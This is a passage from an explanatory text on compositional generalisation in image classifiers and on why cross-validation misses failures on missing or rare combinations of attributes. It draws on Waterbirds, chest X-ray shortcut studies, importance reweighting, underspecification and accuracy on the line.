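Large pretrained models may already have suitable encoders. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, a family of models trained on unlabelled images. With the encoders fixed, they recovered a vector for each attribute value from two combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify the unseen combinations.

If the embeddings had factorised perfectly, every score would have been 100%. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every dataset but did worse on others. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on attributes such as shape, size and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, all the models recognised colour almost perfectly and shape less well.

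The researchers also trained small classifiers on the fixed embeddings. These classifiers don't require any assumption about factorisation. They did better than networks trained from scratch, but their accuracy still depended on how many combinations were in the training data. On the abstract shapes, a small network using the embeddings of a large DINO model scored 70% on unseen combinations after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 95% after training on 93% of them. With CLIP's embeddings, the scores were 64% and 84%.

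### Must the embeddings be linear and orthogonal?

These experiments don't show whether a model could generalise equally well with its embeddings arranged differently. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that it could not, if generalising means meeting three requirements. In their setup, the encoder is fixed, and a developer could train the final layer, which has straight boundaries, on any of several permitted sets of combinations.

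- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the embedding space must lead the final layer to that answer.
- Transferability: whichever permitted set the final layer trains on, it must classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: final layers trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but the paper lists divisibility separately because it sets a minimum size for the embedding. An embedding needs at least k dimensions to recognise every combination of k attributes, however many values each attribute has. For ten attributes with ten values each, the minimum is only ten dimensions.

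The main theorem covers k attributes with two values each and a final layer trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. It applies under either of two rules for the permitted training sets. The first rule permits any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The second permits a set made up of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. If all three requirements hold, the embeddings must factorise linearly, and the direction in which they move when one attribute changes must be perpendicular to the direction for every other attribute.

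For Waterbirds, k is 2 and both rules permit any three of the four groups. The theorem therefore requires the four embeddings to form a rectangle, whereas linear factorisation alone requires only a parallelogram. A skewed parallelogram shows why the right angles matter. Suppose landbirds on land are at (0, 0), landbirds on water at (3, 2), waterbirds on water at (7, 2) and waterbirds on land at (4, 0). This is a perfect factorisation, because changing the bird always adds (4, 0) and changing the background always adds (3, 2). But if waterbirds on land are missing from training, the boundary with the widest margin is x = 5, and the model will classify them as landbirds. Solving for the vectors, as in the example of the blue 0, would place the missing group correctly, but ordinary training only fits a boundary.

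The proof relies on the known result that, when straight boundaries can separate the training examples, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. Suppose the training set has two groups of landbirds and one of waterbirds. The waterbirds' embedding must then lie on the edge of the margin, because the widest margin touches at least one embedding from each class and this is the only one for waterbirds. Each of the four groups is the only one of its class in some permitted training set. Stability means that the boundary is the same for all these training sets, so both groups of waterbirds must lie on one edge of the margin and both groups of landbirds on the other. The proof then shows that the shortest path across the margin connects pictures with the same background. Changing the bird therefore moves the embedding straight across the margin by a fixed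 distance, and changing the background moves it along the margin, so the four embeddings form a rectangle.

The result that embeddings must be linear and orthogonal depends heavily on stability, the requirement that a model's probabilities not depend on which combinations it saw in training. Take the rectangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 0), and move the last corner slightly, to (4.2, 0). All four possible training sets still lead to correct answers for all four groups. But the boundary between the birds is at 2 if waterbirds on land are missing and at 2.1 if waterbirds on water are missing, so the probabilities differ slightly and the model violates stability. Linear and orthogonal embeddings are therefore necessary for a stable model, but a model can make no errors without being stable. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate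 versions of it. They also prove the converse, that under the same conditions linear and orthogonal embeddings are enough for the model to generalise.

They then measured how close real models come, using CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (another model trained on images and captions). On three datasets, including MPI3D, a sum of attribute vectors explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They tested for orthogonality with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same attribute and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different attributes. In a network with random weights, the similarity between attributes was 0.32, so training seems to have made the directions for different attributes more nearly perpendicular.

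With a final layer trained on 10% of the combinations, models whose embeddings factorised better also classified unseen combinations more accurately. This correlation across models supports the theory, but a model with better training data might score higher on both measures for unrelated reasons. Roughly half the variation remained unexplained, so none of these models comes near the ideal that the theorem describes.

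### Which missing groups can a learner infer?

Instead of asking how a model should arrange its embeddings, one can ask which groups the training data contains enough information to infer. Mahajan and colleagues answer this for a family of distributions that they call additive energy distributions. Each attribute value has an energy function that scores how badly a picture x fits that value, and the probability of a picture within a group depends on the sum of the scores:

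p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

The constant Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. A picture has a high probability within the group "waterbird on land" if it fits both "waterbird" and "land", so adding energies amounts to joining the attributes with "and".

Suppose a picture has an energy of 1 for "waterbird", 5 for "landbird", 2 for "land" and 4 for "water". The learner can't observe these numbers separately, but it can learn their sums for the three groups in training: 7 for landbird on land, 9 for landbird on water and 5 for waterbird on water. The energy for the missing group, waterbird on land, is then 7 − 9 + 5 = 3, which matches the true sum, 1 + 2. If the four groups are equally common and have the same constant Z, the picture has an 86% probability of showing a waterbird on land.

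To state the general rule, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a list of ones and zeros. The first two positions stand for waterbird and landbird, and the last two for water and land:

| Group | Weight | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
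| Sum: waterbird on land | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of all groups whose lists are weighted sums of the training groups' lists, where the weights add up to one and may be negative. According to the theorem, if the true and learned distributions both have the additive form and agree on every training group, they also agree on every group in the hull. The learned energies may differ from the true ones by a constant for each group, but Z cancels this difference because probabilities must add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues prove a matching result for classifiers, which don't need to model the pictures themselves, and base a training method on it.

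They also prove that this guarantee can't extend beyond the hull. Suppose the training set contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so bird and background are perfectly confounded. If the first group has weight a, the second must have weight 1 − a, and the sum is (1 − a, a, 1 − a, a). Its first and third entries are always equal, but they differ in both waterbird on land, (1, 0, 0, 1), and landbird on water, (0, 1, 1, 0), so no choice of a produces either combination.

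Training pictures that show only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water don't determine the energy of a waterbird on land. They establish that "landbird" and "land" add up to 7 and that "waterbird" and "water" add up to 5, but not how each total is divided. If "landbird" is 5, "land" is 2, "waterbird" is 1 and "water" is 4, then a waterbird on land has an energy of 3. If "landbird" is 2 and "land" is 5 instead, it has an energy of 6. Both divisions fit the training data equally well, however many pictures there are. The experiment in which each digit had a single colour tested networks on the same problem. A learner might still guess correctly, perhaps because it learned about colours elsewhere, but the training data can't confirm the guess.

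With two attributes, we can check whether a missing group is in the hull by drawing a line between every animal and background that appear together in training. The hull contains a combination if a path along these lines connects its animal to its background. Suppose the training set shows cows and horses in fields and barns, and gulls and seals on beaches and rocks. Every animal appears with two backgrounds and every background with two animals, but no path connects cows to beaches, so the hull doesn't include a cow on a beach. If we add gulls in fields, the learner can infer a cow on a beach as cow in field − gull in field + gull on beach. Adding that group also brings the other six missing combinations into the hull.

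The same check applies to the embeddings. Two combinations per value are enough if they form a single connected pattern, as in the proof by Uselis and colleagues, but not if they fall into separate blocks like these.

### How many groups does it take?

A developer who can choose the groups needs few of them. For k attributes with n values each, Uselis and colleagues give the number as 1 + k(n − 1), which is one starting combination plus every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. With five attributes of ten values each, this is 46 of the 100,000 possible groups.

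If the groups are a random selection, it takes more of them. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the hull contains every combination with a probability of more than 1 − 1/c if the number of groups, drawn with replacement, is at least

2c(md + d ln d),

where m is the number of attributes and d the number of values each can take. With m = 5, d = 10 and c = 10, this comes to 20 × (50 + 23.03), or about 1,460 groups. A random 1.5% of the combinations would therefore be enough with a probability of more than 90%. A sixth attribute would increase the number of combinations from 100,000 to a million, but the required number of groups would rise by only 200.

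The theorem applies only if d is "sufficiently large", and ten may not be large enough, so the figure of 1,460 is only an illustration. The figure also counts groups, not pictures. The theorem assumes that the learner has the exact probabilities for each training group, which for photographs would take many pictures per group.

Real datasets also don't omit combinations at random. Farm animals tend to appear with farm backgrounds and seabirds with coasts, so a large collection of photographs can contain many groups and still have the gap between cows and beaches. Recognising a cow on a beach then depends on whether the collection includes groups that connect the clusters, such as gulls in fields. A developer who finds such a gap may be able to close it by adding a few well-chosen groups, without collecting every missing combination.

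### Do the assumptions hold for photographs?

In a photograph, attributes affect each other's appearance. Grass hides a cow's legs, glare changes its colours, and the cow's shape determines which part of the background is visible. Some earlier theories of compositional generalisation can't describe this because they treat each picture as a sum of layers, one per attribute. Mahajan and colleagues point out that additive energy distributions are more flexible. These add energies instead of pixel values, and the energy function for each attribute, such as shape, size or colour, can depend on the whole picture.

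The assumption that each attribute has its own energy function, and that these add up, covers interactions that are the same for every value of the other attribute. If tall grass hides the legs of all animals, the energy for "field" can be lower for pictures in which the legs are hidden. If evening light turns every animal orange, the energy for the background can include that too. The assumption fails when an interaction is specific to one combination. Bright light on a beach might make a white cow hard to distinguish from the sand while a brown cow remains clear. The energy for "beach" doesn't depend on the cow's colour and the energy for "white" doesn't depend on the background, so their sum may not be able to describe this.

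Occlusion can also remove the evidence that the inference needs. Water usually hides a duck's feet, which are visible on land. If the training set has landbirds on both backgrounds but ducks only on water, no picture in it shows webbed feet. No finite dataset of this kind would reveal how likely webbed feet are among ducks on water, so the learner can't work out what they imply about a duck on land. Mahajan and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by assuming that every possible picture has some probability, however small, in every group. Waterbirds mostly avoids it in practice, because a duck cut out of a picture of a lake still has no visible feet when it is pasted into a forest.

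The theory of embeddings makes no assumption about how the pictures arise. An encoder could in principle give a duck with visible feet and a duck without them the same vector for "duck". Whether it does depends on the encoder and its training. The evidence from photographs is limited because MPI3D shows objects in controlled scenes, without the surf, shadows and partial views of ordinary pictures. Even in those scenes, the models had more trouble with shape than with colour.

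Both approaches also describe a picture as a list of attribute values. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object or how the objects relate to each other. A photograph of a cat on a person and one of a person on a cat would have the same list, so a model could recognise every value in it without identifying which was on top.

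## Why does cross-validation on a fixed dataset not detect these failures?

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, examples from the original dataset that they kept out of training. Cross-validation repeats this test until it has covered every example. Yet a classifier that misses cows on beaches can get an excellent score, because the held-out examples contain the same combinations as the training examples, in about the same proportions.

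### What cross-validation estimates

In k-fold cross-validation, a developer takes the following steps:

1. Divide the dataset at random into k equal parts, called folds. Ten is a common number.
2. Train a classifier on all the folds except the first, and record its errors on the first.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new classifier each time.
4. Average the errors over all the examples.

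Every example therefore tests a classifier that did not train on it. This matters because large networks can memorise their training data. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that classified every training image correctly but got 2.7% of new images wrong. Testing on held-out images reveals errors like these, which don't show up in training accuracy. Cross-validation also helps when data is scarce, because it uses each example for both training and testing.

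If the examples are independent and the inputs in use come from the training distribution, the cross-validation estimate is almost unbiased. It is slightly biased because each classifier trains on slightly less data than the final one will.

The cross-validation estimate has lesser-known limits even under these conditions. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression it is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on datasets of the same size from the same population than of the error of the particular model a developer has trained. They also show that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow, because the errors in different folds are correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to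 be about 1.6 times as wide. Their modified procedure widens the intervals, but it still estimates the error on the training distribution.

To see what happens under a different distribution, we can split the average by group. If n_g of the n examples belong to group g, and the classifiers get a fraction e_g of them wrong when they are held out, then

cross-validation error = Σ (n_g / n) × e_g.

If group g makes up a fraction q_g of the inputs in use, and the error within each group stays the same, then

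error in use = Σ q_g × e_g.

The two sums contain the same group errors with different weights. When a group is absent from the dataset, n_g is zero, so the group adds nothing to the first sum, however badly the classifier does on it. Using more folds or repeating the procedure with a new random division doesn't help, because both only redistribute the same images among the folds.

### A classifier that uses only the background

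A classifier that goes by the background alone gets 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds wrong: the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. The rule is fixed, so retraining it for each fold changes nothing, and the scores follow from the counts:

| Images used for the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation on all 4,795 training images | 95.0% |
| Cross-validation without the 56 waterbirds on land | 96.1% |
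| All four groups equally frequent | 50% |
| Only waterbirds on land, or only landbirds on water | 0% |

The first score has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 94.4% to 95.6%. An interval 1.6 times as wide would still only run from 94.0% to 96.0%. The interval describes how much the score would vary across datasets drawn from the same distribution, and those datasets would also have about 95% of their birds on the usual background.

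The scores are also similar across folds. With ten folds, each contains about 480 images, of which the classifier gets about 24 wrong, and the scores typically differ from 95% by about one point. They are similar because each fold is a sample of the same dataset, so their consistency doesn't show that the classifier is reliable on new combinations of features. A dataset 100 times as large, collected the same way, would reduce the standard error to 0.03 points and leave the score at 95%.

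Deleting the waterbirds on land makes the dataset worse, since they are the clearest evidence that water is not what makes a bird a waterbird. But it raises the score by 1.1 points, because the classifier got 56 of them wrong. Deleting the landbirds on water as well would raise the score to 100%.

### Missing groups

If the 56 waterbirds on land are missing from the dataset, a rule that uses only the bird's shape and a rule that also requires water behind a waterbird both score 100% on every fold, so cross-validation can't distinguish them.

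Cross-validation can provide at most a range of possible accuracies here. A classifier that is perfect on the three other groups could score anywhere from 89% to 100% on the standard Waterbirds test set, depending on its accuracy on the missing group. The range widens as the missing group makes up more of the inputs the classifier receives in use.

The same problem occurs in fault detection, where a new kind of fault may appear after training. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, point out that a random split can be expected to put every known subgroup in both the training and validation sets. The score therefore doesn't measure how the detector behaves on subgroups outside the dataset. Stratified cross-validation, a common refinement that keeps the share of each class the same in every fold, makes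 the folds even more alike. Tan and colleagues instead hold out one whole subgroup at a time.

### Rare groups

If a group is present but rare, cross-validation does count its errors, but the average hides them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds in three ways, using ordinary training (ERM) each time. They weighted the average test accuracy by each group's share of the training set, so it is the quantity that cross-validation on the training set would estimate:

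| How they trained the network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopping after a few passes through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The average accuracies differ by 3.5 points, while the worst-group accuracies differ by more than 53 points. The network in the last row did about as well as the rule that uses only the background. Under the standard settings, if the worst group was waterbirds on land, correcting every error in that group would have raised the average by less than half a point.

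A developer who knows which group each image belongs to can easily detect the problem by reporting the average held-out error for each group separately. The background-only classifier would then score 0% on two groups. But estimates for rare groups are imprecise. If a classifier's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 60%, a score based on 56 images has a standard error of 6.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for the 642 images in the test set.

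Sagawa and colleagues avoided this difficulty by balancing the backgrounds in their validation and test sets. They note that they could do so only because they generated the images themselves, and that developers typically set aside a random part of the training data. Many developers also have no group labels. If they don't know that the background matters, they have no reason to calculate a separate score for birds on unusual backgrounds.

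### Leakage between folds

Cross-validation can also go wrong through leakage, which happens when examples in different folds are not independent. Near-duplicates, or several images from the same source, may fall on both sides of a split, so the held-out examples are not really new.

Medical images are an example, because hospitals often image the same patient several times. One collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. Suppose a patient has four images and a developer assigns them at random to ten folds. When one image is held out, the classifier has almost certainly trained on another image of that patient, because the chance that the other three are in the same fold is 1 in 1,000. If the patient had the same diagnosis each time, the classifier could classify the held-out image correctly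 by recognising the patient's pacemaker or the shape of their ribs.

When a group is missing or rare, cross-validation can still correctly measure average accuracy on the training distribution. Even that estimate is too high if images of the same patient appear in both the training and test folds, because new patients from the same hospital will have no images in the training set. Assigning patients rather than images to folds prevents this leakage.

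Leakage can also hide a failure on an unusual combination even when the developer reports accuracy separately for each group. Suppose a dataset contains 50 photographs of cows on beaches, all of the same herd on the same afternoon. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 45 of them are in the training set each time the other five or so are tested. A classifier could learn to recognise that herd or that beach and score close to 100% on the group, yet fail on cows at any other beach.

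### Reweighting the held-out errors

If cross-validation gives the groups the wrong weights, a natural solution is to correct the weights. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out error by the ratio

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

where p_use(x) and p_train(x) are the probability densities of input x in use and in training. The estimate of the error in use is then

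(1/n) Σ w(x_i) × loss_i,

where loss_i is the loss on example i when it is held out. An input that is twice as common in use as in training counts twice. On average this gives the right answer because the examples occur with density p_train(x), and multiplying that by p_use(x) / p_train(x) leaves p_use(x).

Sugiyama and colleagues prove that, when each fold is a single example, the weighted estimate is exactly unbiased for a classifier trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, model or training method, but it requires the following assumptions:

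- The correct label for a given input, or its probability if the label is uncertain, is the same in training and in use (covariate shift).
- The developer knows the ratio w(x) for every training example.
- The ratio is finite, and every input that occurs in use has some probability of occurring in training.

In one simulation, the task was to fit a straight line to part of a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, with some overlap. Ordinary cross-validation gave heavily biased estimates of the test error, while the weighted version was close to the truth. Using the weighted version to choose a setting of the training method also reduced the average test error from 0.356 to 0.077.

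On Waterbirds, the developer can use one weight per group if the images within each group stay the same. To estimate accuracy with the four groups equally frequent, the weight for each group is 25% divided by its share of the training set:

| Group | Images | Weight | Errors of the background-only classifier | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.51 | 184 | 1,199 |
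| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.41 | 56 | 1,199 |

The weighted errors total about 2,398 out of 4,795, or 50%, which is the correct error rate for equally frequent groups. Reweighting can therefore reveal a failure on a rare group that the ordinary average hides.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the data, in validation or in training. If the 56 waterbirds on land are missing and the developer weights the other three groups equally, a classifier that uses only the background scores 67%, and one that predicts "waterbird" only when it detects both a waterbird's shape and water scores 100%. With all four groups present and weighted equally, they would score 50% and 75%.

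Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they restrict their method to regions with few training examples rather than none. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) illustrate the same point in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* with a dataset for predicting heart failure. If the dataset has few women, a developer can give them more weight, but if it has only men, no weighting can make it resemble the general population.

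A theory of compositional generalisation can sometimes compensate for a group missing from the training data. Under the assumptions of Mahajan and colleagues, for example, the three remaining groups determine what pictures of the fourth look like. A developer can use those assumptions to estimate the error on the fourth group, but can't check them with cross-validation, because they concern pictures the dataset doesn't contain.

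Even for rare groups, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each waterbird on land counts 21 times, so one more error in that group lowers the estimated accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.02 in the ordinary average. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) warns that the weights can vary enormously when some inputs have a very low probability in training. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input dimensions. This is a serious problem for photographs, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Weighting by group avoids this problem, but the developer must know the groups and how common each one will be in use.

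Dockès and colleagues describe a way to estimate the weights without knowing the groups. The developer collects unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will work and trains a second classifier to distinguish them from the original dataset. If the two sets are the same size and the second classifier assigns an image from the dataset an 80% probability of coming from the new setting, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The method requires these probabilities to be accurate. If the second classifier distinguishes the two sets almost perfectly, they overlap very little and reweighting is unlikely to work.

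### Evidence from chest X-rays

A hospital can leave visible traces in its X-rays, such as text markers or differences in contrast. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, these traces predict pneumonia much as water predicts waterbirds.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. From each of these two sources, they set aside 20% of the patients for testing, keeping each patient's images on the same side of the split. They used a single split, not cross-validation, but as in cross-validation, the held-out images came from the same hospitals as the training images. They used the Indiana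 images only for external testing.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Held-out images from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
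| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital networks did significantly worse at the other hospital than on held-out images from their own. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly different from their held-out scores, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a substantial drop. The network trained on images from both hospitals had the largest gap, scoring 0.931 on held-out images and 0.815 in Indiana.

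Much of that 0.931 seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A model that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also tested the network trained on both hospitals on each hospital's images separately, where knowing the hospital was no help. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, close to the scores of the networks trained on each hospital alone.

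To isolate the effect, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was 9% at one and 1% at the other. Models trained on the uneven sets did better on held-out images from the same mixture, but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the hospitals and the overall pneumonia rate stayed the same. Making pneumonia rarer at one hospital raised the held-out score, just as removing waterbirds on land raises the score of the background-only classifier.

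The drop between hospitals is harder to interpret. Indiana was a new hospital, not a new combination of a known hospital and a known disease, and hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. The labeling also differed, since curators read the radiology reports in Indiana, while software extracted the labels from reports at the other two hospitals. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences.

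In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) concluded that recent COVID-19 classifiers similarly relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The classifiers appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers obtained the training images, which they describe as close to ideal for learning shortcuts. In the extreme case, if every positive image came from one hospital and every negative image from another, two of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis would be missing, and a classifier that recognised only the hospital would score 100% in cross-validation.

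Not every dataset has such obvious shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with models designed to detect differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. They detected such differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the models could not detect.

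Performance can drop even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on held-out images from the first set (February 2020 to February 2021) and 0.67 on the second (March 2020 to January 2022). This difference alone does not establish that the classifier used a shortcut, since the second set may have contained harder cases.

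*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically viable models. It gives patient positioning and text on the images as examples of shortcuts.

Testing at another hospital is a better check than cross-validation on the original data, but it can also miss the problem. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on external data do not prove that a classifier relies on signs of disease. For example, if both hospitals use a portable scanner for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises the scanner will do well at both. Dockès and colleagues similarly note that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit for medical studies, independently collected datasets are all likely to have too few of them.

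## Can held-out accuracy at least pick the better model?

A held-out score that is too high can still be useful if the classifier with the higher score also does better on new combinations. A developer could then choose between classifiers without knowing how far their accuracy will fall in use.

This doesn't always work. Suppose one classifier for Waterbirds uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. Another uses only the background, which gives it 95% on held-out data. Their accuracy in use depends on how many birds appear on the less usual background:

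| Birds on the unusual background | Bird-only classifier | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in the training set) | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% (as in the test set) | 90% | 50% |

A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the background classifier, and with 4,795 images its five-point lead is too large to be due to chance. It is ten points more accurate on birds in their usual surroundings but 90 points less accurate on birds in unusual ones.

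### Models that tie on held-out data

In that example, high held-out accuracy conflicts with good performance on new combinations. Held-out accuracy can also fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. Training on the Waterbirds dataset with the waterbirds on land removed is an example, because a rule that uses only the bird's shape and a rule that also requires water both score 100% on held-out data.

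Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe a similar case, in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. If the object and the setting predict the label equally well, the developer has to specify that the label refers to the object. A general preference for shape wouldn't solve the problem, because it may make sense to prioritise colour for some tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. They conclude that held-out accuracy can't identify the best model for a new distribution without further assumptions.

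D'Amour and colleagues tested whether underspecification affects real systems by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They then compared the copies on held-out data and on stress tests, test sets designed to probe a particular weakness.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The models were stress-tested on ImageNet images with artificial corruptions at their highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions.

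| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Held-out accuracy was little help in predicting which copies would do better on corrupted images. The confidence intervals for all the correlations between the two accuracies included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

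The copies differed most on pixelated images, but pixelation is a different problem from new combinations. ObjectNet is closer to the cow on the beach, and the copies varied only about twice as much on it as on ImageNet images of the same classes. All the copies did badly on ObjectNet, so an unlucky seed can't explain most of the drop. But changing the seed gives only a few of the models that training could produce, and D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a conservative test.

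They also tested a medical system that detects the eye disease diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and stress-tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the 3,712 standard test images, and the difference was larger than the small sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. This is indirect evidence about new combinations such as cows on beaches, because a new camera type is a new attribute value.

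An experiment with text is more direct, because it measured how much each model relied on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, with different random seeds to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The shortcut was to guess from the stereotypical gender of a profession. All the versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. To measure reliance on the shortcut, the researchers calculated how strongly each version's gender associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the version's accuracy.

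How much the seed matters seems to depend on the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, compared training runs on ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. On eight of them, the standard deviation across runs averaged 2.6% out of distribution and 2.0% in distribution, which they consider comparable. They suggest this may be because their training data came from several sources and they used separate out-of-distribution data to choose between models. Some of these standard deviations are based on as few as three runs, so the figures are rough.

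The seed mattered more on the two datasets they left out of the average. On CivilComments, a task of recognising toxic comments that may mention various demographic groups, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst group. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of examples in that group. But to judge a model on unusual combinations, we need its accuracy on small groups, so the average over the other eight datasets is only partly reassuring.

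### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for choosing models by held-out accuracy comes from comparing models that differ much more than copies of one model trained with different seeds. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on data from a different distribution. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points lay close to a rising line for many distribution shifts.

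The line is straight only after a transformation. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through the raw percentages could hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. They then fit

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy).

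Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 1. A model with 84.1% accuracy on held-out data should get 69.1% on the new data, because 84.1% is 1 on the probit scale and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 converts back to 69.1%. A model with 97.7% should get 93.3%. Both do worse on the new data, but the better model stays ahead. The held-out ranking is correct as long as b is positive and the points are close to the line.

These are the R² values for some of the shifts:

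| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
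| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not away from it. For shifts like these, a developer can improve accuracy on new data by improving held-out accuracy, although Miller and colleagues leave open whether this is the best way.

The fit is weakest for the wildlife cameras, where the background is part of what changes. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

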